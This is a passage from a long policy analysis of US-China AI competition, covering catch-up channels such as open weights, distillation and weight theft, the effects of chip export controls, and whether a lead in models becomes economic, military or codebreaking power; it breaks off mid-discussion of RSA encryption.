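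That increase is too small to show that open models are falling behind. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, a leading open model, spans about 11 points on its capabilities index, which is more than the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

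Nobody can reverse a release of model weights, because every copy works without the developer. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them publicly within about a week, and takedown requests couldn't remove every copy. The AI Security Institute calls the misuse risk from capable open models "persistent and irreversible".

A model's release is easy to notice, and hosting sites can count the downloads. But the files usually come without the training data or a full description of the training method, so a state that downloads them doesn't learn how to build the next model.

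Open weights make distillation more effective as well. A developer can see all of an open model's probabilities and reasoning, and can query it without an account that the provider might close. If one Chinese company copies a skill from Claude and releases its model, every other developer, including American ones, can copy the skill from that model.

### Stealing weights and trade secrets

Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets the model without waiting for a release. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) defines five levels of protection, each based on the attackers it should stop.

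| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Resources RAND assumes they have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
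| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND judged that level 5, its highest security level, was not yet possible and would take at least five years to reach, probably with help from national security agencies. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 but did not aim to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. A government that believed a model would decide the balance of power would probably make stealing it a top priority, so level 5 is the relevant level here.

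No state is publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights. Prosecutors have instead brought cases over the taking of designs and know-how. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The secrets concerned Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. A jury convicted the engineer in January 2026. In December 2025, South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over the alleged leak of Samsung's memory technology to CXMT, the company that China's supply of AI memory largely depends on.

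Laboratories have had other breaches and leaks. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of their technology, but reportedly didn't reach the systems that held the models. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, but no model weights. In early 2024 an employee of a company that used Mistral's models leaked the weights of one of the French developer's older models, so weights can also leak through a laboratory's partners.

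A model's weights fill very large files, so developers can limit how fast data leaves their servers and watch for unusual transfers. If they miss a theft as it happens, they may never learn of it. A spy agency has good reason to use a stolen model secretly, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has happened.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, including the failed experiments that came before, but still needs chips to run it. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so running a single copy requires at least 13 Nvidia H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each.

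One copy can serve many tasks at once, so large-scale use takes fewer chips than this suggests. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a server with eight Nvidia H800s generated about 14,800 tokens a second with its R1 model. At that rate, 100,000 AI agents each generating 50 tokens a second would need about 2,700 chips, plus more to process their input. If a stolen frontier model needed ten times as much computing power, the agents would need about 27,000 chips, equivalent to a third of the computing power at Huawei's Horinger site. China could therefore run a stolen model on a large scale. It would still have far fewer copies than the United States, and Iran or North Korea would struggle to run as many as China.

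### Learning from papers and people

Developers can learn new ideas from published research and, just as usefully, learn that an approach works. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, and several other developers built their own reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

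Research papers usually leave out the failed attempts and small adjustments that made a method work. Researchers who change employers take much of that knowledge with them. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, came from OpenAI, and Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind to lead AI research at ByteDance. Such moves are usually legal and easy to see, but nobody can tell how much of what a researcher passes on is general skill and how much is confidential information from a former employer.

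People and ideas also move the other way. Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay, and that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. American developers read DeepSeek's papers. A follower that learns a new method must still test it and start a new training run, which might take three months, and the leader makes further progress in that time.

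American developers have become more secretive. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, training compute and mix of data, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out all three. Google began hiding Gemini's reasoning from users, and Lambert thinks it probably did so for fear of distillation. Chinese laboratories still publish more about their methods, but in 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Secrecy slows copying, but a company that sells a new kind of model still reveals that such a model is possible.

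### Ranking the channels

| Rank | Channel | Likely delay behind the leader | What the follower gets |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stolen weights | Days, perhaps even before release | The complete model |
| 2 | Open weights | About four months, the average lag of the best open models | A complete but weaker model |
| 3 | Distillation | Weeks for a narrow skill, months for a whole new model | Many of the teacher's skills, less reliably |
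| 4 | Papers and staff | Months to years | Methods, but no model |

A follower that wants one narrow skill can get it faster through distillation than by waiting for an open model, but distillation is less complete. Theft is the fastest and most complete route, but it is also the hardest to carry out, whereas distillation and open releases already happen on a large scale.

For a state that wanted to overtake the leader, the order would be almost reversed. A stolen model starts to go out of date immediately, and distillation depends on someone else having a better model. Researchers who know how to build the next model are more useful, provided the state has enough chips for their experiments.

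## Estimating what export controls have changed

American export controls may explain much of China's lag in AI or rather little. Their effect on the models is the difference between two numbers:

effect = lag with the controls − lag without them.

Analysts can measure the gap between American and Chinese models, but they have to estimate what it would have been without export controls. With more chips, a strong Chinese model might have been stronger or come out sooner, so its release doesn't show that the controls failed. American companies also had a head start and more money, and these and other causes could explain a persistent gap even if the controls had little effect.

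| Other cause | How it complicates the comparison |
|---|---|
| Capital | American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones in late 2025, according to McGuire. Some gap would exist anyway, though Chinese companies may spend less partly because they can't buy the chips. |
| Leaks | Smuggled and rented chips make the controls look weaker than fully enforced ones would be. |
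| Stockpiles | Chinese companies bought foreign chips and memory before the rules tightened, which delays the effect. |
| Distillation | Copying from American models can keep Chinese ones close to the frontier when chips are short. |
| Beijing's limits | Chinese officials keep out some chips that Washington allows, so part of the shortage is their choice. |

The last of these has become large. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, says that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing would not approve large imports. Together, these chips have more than half the computing power of all the AI chips China will probably make this year.

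But the controls may also have caused Beijing's refusal. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) argues that Chinese officials stopped trusting American suppliers after Washington allowed the H20, banned it and then allowed it again. If so, lifting the controls now would not have the same effect as never having imposed them. Chinese companies would probably have bought American chips freely if there had never been controls, but Beijing may not let them if the controls are lifted now.

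### Effects on equipment, chips, models and markets

The controls have had their clearest effect on chipmaking equipment. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the historian Chris Miller points out that SMIC would have received its first extreme-ultraviolet machine in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale, which is well documented. He also makes the reasonable guess that SMIC would then have bought many more, with state support, and become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC.

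Huawei's sales understate this effect, because TSMC unknowingly made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, which Huawei ordered through a shell company. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so these were enough for almost 1.5 million, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 by March 2026. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of those chips SMIC could have made by itself.

Chinese chip-equipment makers have gained from the controls. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, reports that their share of China's equipment market was less than 15% before the controls and rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Since December 2025, Beijing has required chip factories that want to expand to buy at least half their equipment domestically. The controls didn't cause all of this growth, because China had wanted its own chip industry for years before they began. China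 still imported a record $51.1 billion of equipment, mostly from countries other than the United States.

Prices are useful evidence about the supply of chips. AsiaOne's report cites one unnamed person who said that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (over $800,000) in mainland China by late October, about three times as much as a year earlier. Beijing's import limits probably explain much of that increase, because Washington was licensing the H200. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington still bars, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered over three million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no licence, with a total list price of more than $35 billion, so Huawei probably cannot supply all they need.

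The evidence on training is more mixed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." According to McGuire, DeepSeek again named computing power as its main constraint in its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model. These statements are fairly credible because they contradict Beijing's claim that the controls don't work, but a founder may prefer to blame a chip shortage for his company falling behind.

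Miller nevertheless concluded in July 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. By Epoch AI's scores, Chinese models' lag behind American ones was then close to its smallest, and it had roughly doubled by December. Miller had warned that the gap might grow once American companies built much larger data centres.

Running models for users requires chips every day, so a shortage is harder to hide. After releasing R1 in early 2025, DeepSeek had to restrict access for paying developers, presumably because it had too few chips to serve them. Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent Cloud, said in 2025 that a lack of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI by making it scarcer or more expensive.

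Miller cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been idle in 2025, many in badly run data centres owned by state companies. China can have idle chips and still face a shortage, because a cloud company can't run a reliable service on weak chips scattered among small sites. Software adds to the problem. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Huawei's Ascend chips, found that a popular program for running models offered only some of the features on Ascend that it has on Nvidia chips, and that the features available varied by version.

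The shortage hasn't prevented mass use of generative AI in China. More than 700 million people there had used it by the end of June 2026, according to an official estimate reported in the Global Times article *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026). A chatbot that answers a few questions a day needs much less computing power than an agent that works for hours, so the number of users is weak evidence about whether China could run agents on the same scale.

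The controls have left Chinese chips with almost no market outside China. Chips designed by American companies provided 96% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to Stanford figures in the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. In July 2025 Miller could find only one announced foreign deal for Huawei AI chips, for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government retracted it. Chinese models have done far better abroad because customers can download them and run them on Nvidia hardware. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the United States and its allies as dominant in chips and cloud computing but level with China in models.

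### What DeepSeek shows

Both sides of the debate cite DeepSeek. When its R1 model came out in January 2025, Brookings (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use chips more efficiently. A month later, RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) called that view flawed. RAND argued that American companies also work constantly on efficiency, and that DeepSeek had trained V3, R1's base model, with Nvidia chips because Huawei's weren't good enough.

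V3 and R1 are a poor test of the present rules because DeepSeek trained them on H800s, which the first controls allowed Nvidia to sell. R1 showed what a very good team could do with those chips.

Export controls could backfire by pushing a developer to use its chips more efficiently. In a simple model, a developer's progress depends on C × E, where C is the computing power of its chips and E is how much its methods get out of each unit. If controls cut C to a third, the developer comes out ahead only if scarcity makes E more than three times as high as it would otherwise have been and rivals don't copy the new methods. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so American developers can apply them to far more chips.

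DeepSeek's later record is consistent with export controls having a delayed effect. R1 was one to four months behind the American frontier at its release, and V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April 2026. In between, DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's chips. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was five to six months behind that month under the same controls, so chips alone can't explain why DeepSeek fell further behind.

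V4's technical report also contains the plainest admission of a shortage. It attributed the Pro version's very limited throughput to "constraints in high-end computing power", as China AI Dispatch's *The Week the Race Happened* notes, and said that prices would fall when Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived in large numbers. DeepSeek at first charged up to 12 times as much for Pro as for the smaller Flash version. A month later it made a 75% discount on Pro permanent, Digital Pakistan reports, without confirming whether it had more Ascend chips. Since the large deliveries were not due until the second half of the year, the original price may have reflected marketing as much as scarcity.

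Investors also seem to have stopped expecting efficient Chinese models to reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day after DeepSeek released R1 but rose more than 4% on the day V4 came out, according to Weijin's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

DeepSeek's record best supports Miller's view. The controls didn't stop a talented Chinese company from building near-frontier models, but they limited how widely it could offer them and probably how quickly it could train the next ones.

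### The case for tighter controls and the H200 calculation

McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the controls are working and should remain. His strongest argument is a calculation from December 2025, just after President Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips. He estimated that if Nvidia sent China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could make in any single year until 2028 or 2029.

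The calculation is easy to check. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so three million of them are three million H100 equivalents. Converting McGuire's two forecasts for Huawei with the rates from Epoch AI (0.76 for an Ascend 910C and 0.51 for an Ascend 950) gives:

| | Median forecast | High forecast |
|---|---:|---:|
| Huawei chips in 2026, half 910C and half 950 | 1 million | 2 million |
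| H100 equivalents in 2026 | 0.6 million | 1.3 million |
| Huawei chips in 2027, all 950 | 2 million | 4 million |
| H100 equivalents in 2027 | 1.0 million | 2.0 million |

Even the high forecast stays below three million in both years. The next chip, the Ascend 960, should be about as fast as an H100, so Huawei would have to make three million of them in 2028 to match the imports. If Huawei grew steadily from 0.88 million H100 equivalents in 2026 to Epoch's very optimistic figure of 12 to 18 million in 2030, it would pass three million in 2028.

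The arithmetic is sound, but the scenario depends on several assumptions:

- **Washington allows three million.** The January 2026 rule capped China's H200s at half the number Nvidia shipped to American customers. Three million for China would mean six million for Americans, which is more than all the AI chips Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2026.
- **Beijing lets them in.** It has mostly refused.
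- **China has no other source.** McGuire counted only chips that China could legally acquire at home. Smuggled and rented chips would make the H200s a smaller addition.
- **Peak speed is a fair measure.** Huawei's chips often fall short of their specifications, so this assumption probably makes the H200s look less valuable than they are.

McGuire also assumed that four Chinese companies would share the chips equally and that each could put its 750,000 chips in one data centre. Such a data centre would have been almost three times as large as the biggest in the world in December 2025. A year later it would be about two-thirds the size of Colossus 2, so any advantage from a single large shipment would soon fade.

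Actual sales were much smaller. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them without saying why. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, or less than 3% of McGuire's three million. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $18 billion at that price, which is hard to reconcile with $2.4 billion in sales unless Nvidia sold many of them in other quarters or hadn't yet recorded the sales.

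McGuire's prediction about the models therefore remains untested. He also thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips, which now looks less likely because Beijing then restricted the better chips too. Beijing might still be holding out for Blackwells, but the evidence better fits Brookings' explanation that it would accept weaker models for now to build up its own chip industry.

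### The case that controls spur China on

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will largely fail because smugglers get around them, better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and countries benefit from using AI widely as well as from having the best model. The paper concedes that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, so its argument is strongest against a policy that relies only on chip controls. It recommends adding controls on access to models and cloud computing.

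The argument that controls push China toward self-sufficiency is more serious, because it concerns the next decade. American restrictions gave Chinese chip designers, toolmakers and memory companies customers who might otherwise have bought better foreign products. Tao quotes a Chinese industry analyst who expects that a long halt in H200 shipments would speed up the move to domestic chips. Chris Clague of the International Institute for Strategic Studies says pressure has also made Chinese companies more secretive, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how good their technology is.

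The controls also cost American companies money. The Internet Governance Project cites estimates by Federal Reserve economists that U.S. export controls since 2010 reduced the market value of affected American suppliers by a total of $158 billion, and that of the Chinese companies targeted by $18 billion. Those estimates cover many kinds of goods and reflect what investors expected. By comparison, Nvidia alone was worth more than $5 trillion by April 2026.

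Cold War experience suggests that both sides are partly right. The American Action Forum notes that the Western committee that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc delayed the bloc's access to technology but did not prevent it. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, reaches the same conclusion about China and recommends combining narrow controls with more investment in American research.

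Chinese analysts don't claim that the shortage has been harmless. In Tao's article, which ran in a state newspaper, the telecom expert Xiang Ligang concedes that the gap between the top Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", and points to the cost of large training clusters. But he expects China to do as well as the United States or better at making useful AI cheap.

### Whether AI progress has hit a wall

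The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) argued that strict controls made sense only if superintelligence was close, because a delay of a few years could then be decisive. But it also argued that AI scaling "seems to have hit a wall" and that the leading models were becoming interchangeable. If so, the main effect of the controls is that American companies lose their largest foreign market.

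Later events in 2026 weakened that premise. In June the Trump administration restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models because of their hacking ability, which it would have had little reason to do if the models were an interchangeable commodity. The faster pace that METR measured at Anthropic and the widening American lead on the Artificial Analysis index also count against the idea that progress has stalled.

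None of this proves that superintelligence is close, but an argument for loosening the controls can no longer start from a plateau.

Brookings' reasoning also leaves out the cases in between. Even without superintelligence, a few months' delay can be valuable if it gives hospitals and power companies time to fix flaws that a new model could exploit. If superintelligence were only a year away, new controls on chipmaking equipment would come too late, because withholding machines takes years to reduce the number of chips in data centres.

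### How many months the controls may account for

A rough calculation can put bounds on the effect so far. McGuire reports that the computing power used in frontier training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If computing power alone determined how good a model was, a country with 1/k of the leader's computing power would be behind by

12 × ln k / ln 4.2 months.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note from Rhodium Group, puts American computing power at about six times what Chinese companies can use at home and abroad. For k = 6, the formula gives a lag of 15 months. The actual lag is about seven months, so Chinese developers make up roughly half of the predicted lag through efficiency, copying and putting their best chips into a few projects.

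Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China. Suppose that without them China would now have a quarter of the world's AI computing power and the United States the rest, so that k = 3. The formula then gives a lag of nine months. If Chinese developers again made up half of that, the real lag would be four to five months, and the controls would account for about three of today's seven months. If their methods instead saved the same eight months as they do now, the real lag would be about one month, and the controls would account for about six.

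Differences in spending could make these figures much smaller. If American companies would have had five times as much computing power even without the controls, because they spend so much more, the controls would account for only about one or two months. The calculation also ignores the chips that SMIC might have made with better machines, and including them would increase the estimated effect. One to six months is therefore a reasonable range, and about three months is a fair guess.

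The effect of export controls could grow. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement, with an end to smuggling, unregulated rentals and H200 licences, would double the gap in computing power in 2027, from six times to 12 times. By the formula, this would lengthen the lag by as much as six months. Under a looser policy, in which Chinese companies rent chips from American cloud providers, the gap would peak at seven times in 2027. By 2030, the size of the gap depends heavily on production at China's own factories.

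| American computing power in 2030, as a multiple of China's | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Looser controls | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

If Chinese production grows at the same rate under either policy, strict enforcement widens the gap. But if critics are right that strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly, while looser controls would keep growth slow, the gap in 2030 is fivefold under either policy. Strict enforcement would still give the United States a larger lead in 2027. The dispute over whether strict controls backfire is therefore partly about whether the next two years matter more than the years after 2030.

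### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The rule on remote access offers the best test so far, because it affects some Chinese companies more than others. ByteDance was working with a Malaysian company on a project with about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the Internet Governance Project. That is roughly as much computing power as Huawei's entire Horinger site. Data centres like this may soon have to stop serving Chinese companies. If a lack of chips is holding Chinese models back, companies that lose rented chips should fall further behind over the following year than companies that train in China. If both groups keep pace with the frontier on held-out tests, Chatham House's view becomes more convincing.

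Beijing could provide a second test by releasing the H200s in Hong Kong. If the recipients' models clearly improved relative to other Chinese companies' models within a year or so, that would support McGuire's view. Either test would be harder to interpret if American developers stopped distillation at the same time, so analysts would need to compare companies that had relied on distillation to a similar extent.

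If the self-sufficiency argument is right, Chinese factories will produce more chips, especially high-bandwidth memory, than analysts had forecast before the latest restrictions. The argument would gain a lot of support if a Chinese company trained a model entirely on domestic chips and independent testers found it as capable as the best American models.

Brookings' condition is harder to test, because superintelligence could arrive soon after a period when progress looked ordinary. The most useful sign would be whether developers with more chips pull steadily ahead of those with fewer as AI does more of the research, both within the United States and between the two countries.

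## Judging whether better models become national power

A lead of six to eight months in AI models affects the balance of power only if whoever holds it can turn it into wealth, military strength or knowledge of other countries' secrets. That takes five steps, and AI shortens some of them much more than others.

| Step | What has to happen | Does AI shorten the delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Officials, soldiers and companies get to use the model, with enough chips to run it | Hardly. Access waits on contracts, security clearances and the supply of chips. |
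| Integration | Engineers connect the model to data, software and equipment | Partly. AI can write much of the software, but people decide which data it may see. |
| Trained people | Users learn what the model does well and where it fails | Largely. A model can teach its users and do part of their work. |
| Factories | Companies build the new weapons, robots or power stations | A little. Designs arrive sooner, but construction still takes time. |
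| Changed organisations | Institutions rearrange who does what and who decides | Hardly. The people who would lose jobs or budgets often resist. |

Even in the country with the best models, the military can have trouble getting access to them. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, but it later fell out with the Pentagon over limits on their use. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reports that the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud. The military therefore can't build them into weapons, and it would lose access to them if an enemy cut the connection.

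Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at CNAS, describes faster progress with ordinary office use. The Pentagon has given three million people access to language models, and more than a million have used them (Scharre, 2026). Since January, Pentagon officials who refuse a request for data have had to justify the refusal within seven days. No model could have removed that obstacle, because access to the data depended on officials' permission.

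Some manufacturing delays also come from slow decisions. Scharre recalls that the Pentagon failed for years to buy enough armoured vehicles to protect troops from roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. After the defence secretary made them a priority in 2007, the military fielded 10,000 in about a year and a half.

Reorganisation can take decades. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Many owners had simply replaced the steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) suggests that today's users of AI may be at the equivalent of the single-motor stage.

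### Ding's argument that adoption decides

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country rises more by putting new technology to work across its economy than by inventing it first. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which almost every industry can use. To adopt them widely, a country needs many ordinary engineers more than a few brilliant laboratories.

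Japan's challenge to the United States is one of his cases. By the late 1980s Japanese companies sold more semiconductors than American companies did and led the world in consumer electronics. The Japanese government had also launched a ten-year project in 1982 to build a new generation of intelligent computers. Many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economic power.

*From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of Ding's book, gives his explanation for why the United States stayed ahead of Japan. It had far more software engineers and computer scientists, so American companies of all kinds could put computers to use. American productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995 to nearly 3% in the following decade, and much of the improvement came from industries that used computers, such as shops and wholesalers. Japan's economy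 was almost three-quarters the size of the American one in 1995 and less than 40% ten years later.

Adoption can't explain all of that. The yen also fell against the dollar, Japan's workforce was ageing, and its banks were struggling with bad loans after a huge property bubble burst. But Japan's lead in chips did not prevent any of this, which suggests that a lead in AI models wouldn't necessarily make a country more powerful.

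If Ding is right that wide adoption takes decades, a quick bid for dominance looks unlikely to succeed. Rivals would have time to copy the technology, and a lead of a few months would hardly matter. In an interview with The Wire China, he also argued that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies through its economy.

### When AI does the work itself

Aschenbrenner and others expect AI to break this pattern. A sufficiently capable AI agent could read a company's manuals, learn its software and start work like a newly hired remote employee, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory. Once one copy has learned a job, every other copy can know it too. The employer might not need to retrain anyone or reorganize much.

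This is a good reply for computer work, but a weaker one for construction, nursing or infantry combat. Employers also have to trust the agent with passwords, money and legal responsibility. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most military AI programmes stall after the prototype, before people trust them in operations.

If AI does the work, the number of chips also limits the size of the workforce. On the earlier estimate for a stolen frontier model, 27,000 chips of roughly H100 speed could run 100,000 busy agents. At that rate, all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 could run about three million agents, and Nvidia's could run about 85 million. The estimate is very rough, and Nvidia's customers are all over the world. But three million agents would add little to China's workforce of more than 700 million people. China's chip shortage would therefore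 do it more harm if AI does the work than if AI only helps people do it.

Recent figures don't show clearly which country is ahead in adoption. The Cipher Brief cites Stanford's AI Index, which puts American adoption at 28%, only 24th in the world. The official Chinese estimate is that more than 700 million people, about half the population, have used generative AI. But that includes anyone who has tried a chatbot once, and the American figure may use a stricter test. Neither measures how many companies have reorganised their work around AI, which matters most in Ding's theory. The size of the economy matters as well, since Singapore has 61% adoption, far more than the United States, but is too small to dominate other countries.

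### Economic growth

Faster economic growth is the most plausible way for AI to give one country lasting supremacy without a surprise breakthrough in weapons, but it would probably take many years. A country with 90% of the world's output could build more of almost any weapon than all its rivals combined.

The simplest growth model assumes steady rates. If a country produces R times as much as the rest of the world combined, and grows at a rate of g while the rest grows at h, then after t years the ratio is

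R × ((1 + g) / (1 + h))^t.

China produces about 17% of the world's output at market exchange rates, so R is about 0.2. If the rest of the world grows at 3% a year, the model gives these results:

| China's annual growth | Years until it produces half the world's output | Years until it produces 90% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 82 | 197 |
| 10% | 24 | 58 |
| 30% | 7 | 16 |

China's economy grew at nearly 10% a year for about three decades after 1978, which was extraordinary. No large economy has come close to sustaining 30% a year. To do so, a country would probably need AI and robots that could replace most workers and build more of themselves.

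In other models, growth itself speeds up. The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that for most of history more people meant more ideas, and better technology then supported still more people. AI could restart that cycle if extra output paid for more chips and robots, which then did more research and produced more output. If an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, its output after t years is

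Y = Y₀ / (1 − g₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output and g₀ the starting growth rate. Suppose the leader's economy is twice as big as its rival's, so that it starts at 20% growth and the rival at 10%. After four and a half years the leader's output has risen tenfold and the rival's by only 80%, and the leader is now 11 times as big. Half a year later the formula gives the leader infinite output, so it must break down before then.

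The result depends on some demanding assumptions:

- **AI and robots can do nearly everything.** If a fifth of the work still needs people at the old pace, total output can rise at most fivefold.
- **Nothing else runs short.** Energy, minerals, land and building permits would all have to keep up.
- **Rivals can't copy the methods.** An economy of similar size that stays eight months behind a leader growing at 30% is never more than about 16% smaller.
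- **Rivals wait.** They would see the boom in trade figures and satellite images, and could form alliances, cut off supplies or attack.

The third assumption looks weakest, because models and methods now spread so quickly. Producing half the world's output is also not enough to give a country a decisive advantage. By common estimates, the United States made roughly half the world's manufactured goods at the end of the Second World War, yet it could not force Soviet troops out of eastern Europe.

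There was little sign of explosive growth in early 2026. Pruet and colleagues estimated that the United States had more than five million AI chips, which in a single day could produce several times as much text as all the books ever written. Yet they concluded that either the models weren't capable enough or people hadn't found the right ways to use that output to transform national power. They leave open whether computing power will become a decisive national resource. OpenAI's caution on this point is fairly credible because the company would benefit if computing power did become decisive.

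### Military force

The clearest test so far was the American war with Iran, which lasted 39 days in early 2026. American forces used language models to rank targets and plan strikes, probably the first significant use of such models in battle. American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes, according to *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), Foreign Affairs' introduction to Scharre's essay. Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, and its attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. Seven American service members died. In June the Iranian regime still held power and controlled traffic through the Strait of Hormuz.

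The Internet Governance Project takes this as a sign that a technological lead doesn't guarantee victory, and doubts that a six-to-nine-month lead in chips would decide a war between the United States and China. But the losses were very one-sided, and the United States did not invade. The war shows that a battlefield edge may not be enough to overthrow a government from the air, but it is much weaker evidence of what far more capable AI could do.

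Scharre argues that drones and AI are narrowing the gap between stronger and weaker forces. A Shahed, the Iranian attack drone, costs about $35,000, or perhaps only $7,000, while a Patriot missile to shoot it down costs $4 million, at least 114 times as much. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. Scharre thinks AI will spread in the same way, because companies develop it and sell it worldwide, so every army and armed group will have today's tools within months.

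He supports this with a study by Stephen Biddle, who found that opponents in land wars between 1956 and 1992 were on average less than three years apart in military technology. If opponents in most wars have similar equipment, skill decides many of those wars. Britain built the first aircraft carriers but fell behind the United States and Japan before the Second World War, partly because it put the air force in charge of the navy's aircraft.

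Scharre's argument is convincing for small drones and less so for AI. Even for drones, the high cost of shooting them down may not last, since Merops, a new American interceptor, costs about $15,000. According to an article in Foreign Affairs, cheap drones have done so well in Ukraine partly because neither side controls the air or can manoeuvre with large armoured forces. An air force that could destroy the drone factories and launch sites might face fewer drones. For AI, Scharre himself compares computing power to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age. If he is right, an army that can run 20 times as many copies of a model as its rival will have an advantage, even if both use the same model.

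China has some advantages of its own. The Chinese company DJI dominates the market for small drones, and even expensive American-made drones often contain Chinese parts. The Cipher Brief reports that China is writing drone swarms into its military doctrine, involving civilian AI companies in modernising its army, and using DeepSeek's models in military healthcare. But these are plans and purchases, and the Chinese army hasn't fought a major war since 1979. Nobody outside the army knows how well its AI works, and even its commanders may not know.

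American critics worry more about their own institutions. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that the US military's problem with AI is institutional, not technological. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) goes further, saying the Iran war revealed a military "increasingly crippled by its own obsolescence", much like Russia's in Ukraine. That seems exaggerated for a force that dominated Iran's skies, but both works support Scharre's point that an army with worse AI could gain more from it than its rival by changing faster.

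On this evidence, adding AI to existing forces gives an edge but leaves a large opponent able to fight back. AI-driven research might give a larger advantage. As an illustration, not a forecast, Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times as fast. By 2040 the world would have a century's worth of normal progress, long before the newest American missile submarines were due to retire. If only one country had the resulting sensors, it could threaten the submarines on which nuclear deterrence partly rests. That country would still need years to build and deploy the equipment.

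### Intelligence and cyber power

A brief lead could matter most in codebreaking, because one mathematical discovery can expose millions of messages without any new factories. Much of the internet relies on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key. In RSA, one of the main methods, the public part of the key contains a number

N = p × q,

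where p and q are secret prime numbers. Multiplying them is easy. But with an N of more than 600 digits, a common size, nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover p and q. Anyone who found one could work out the secret keys and read the messages they protect.

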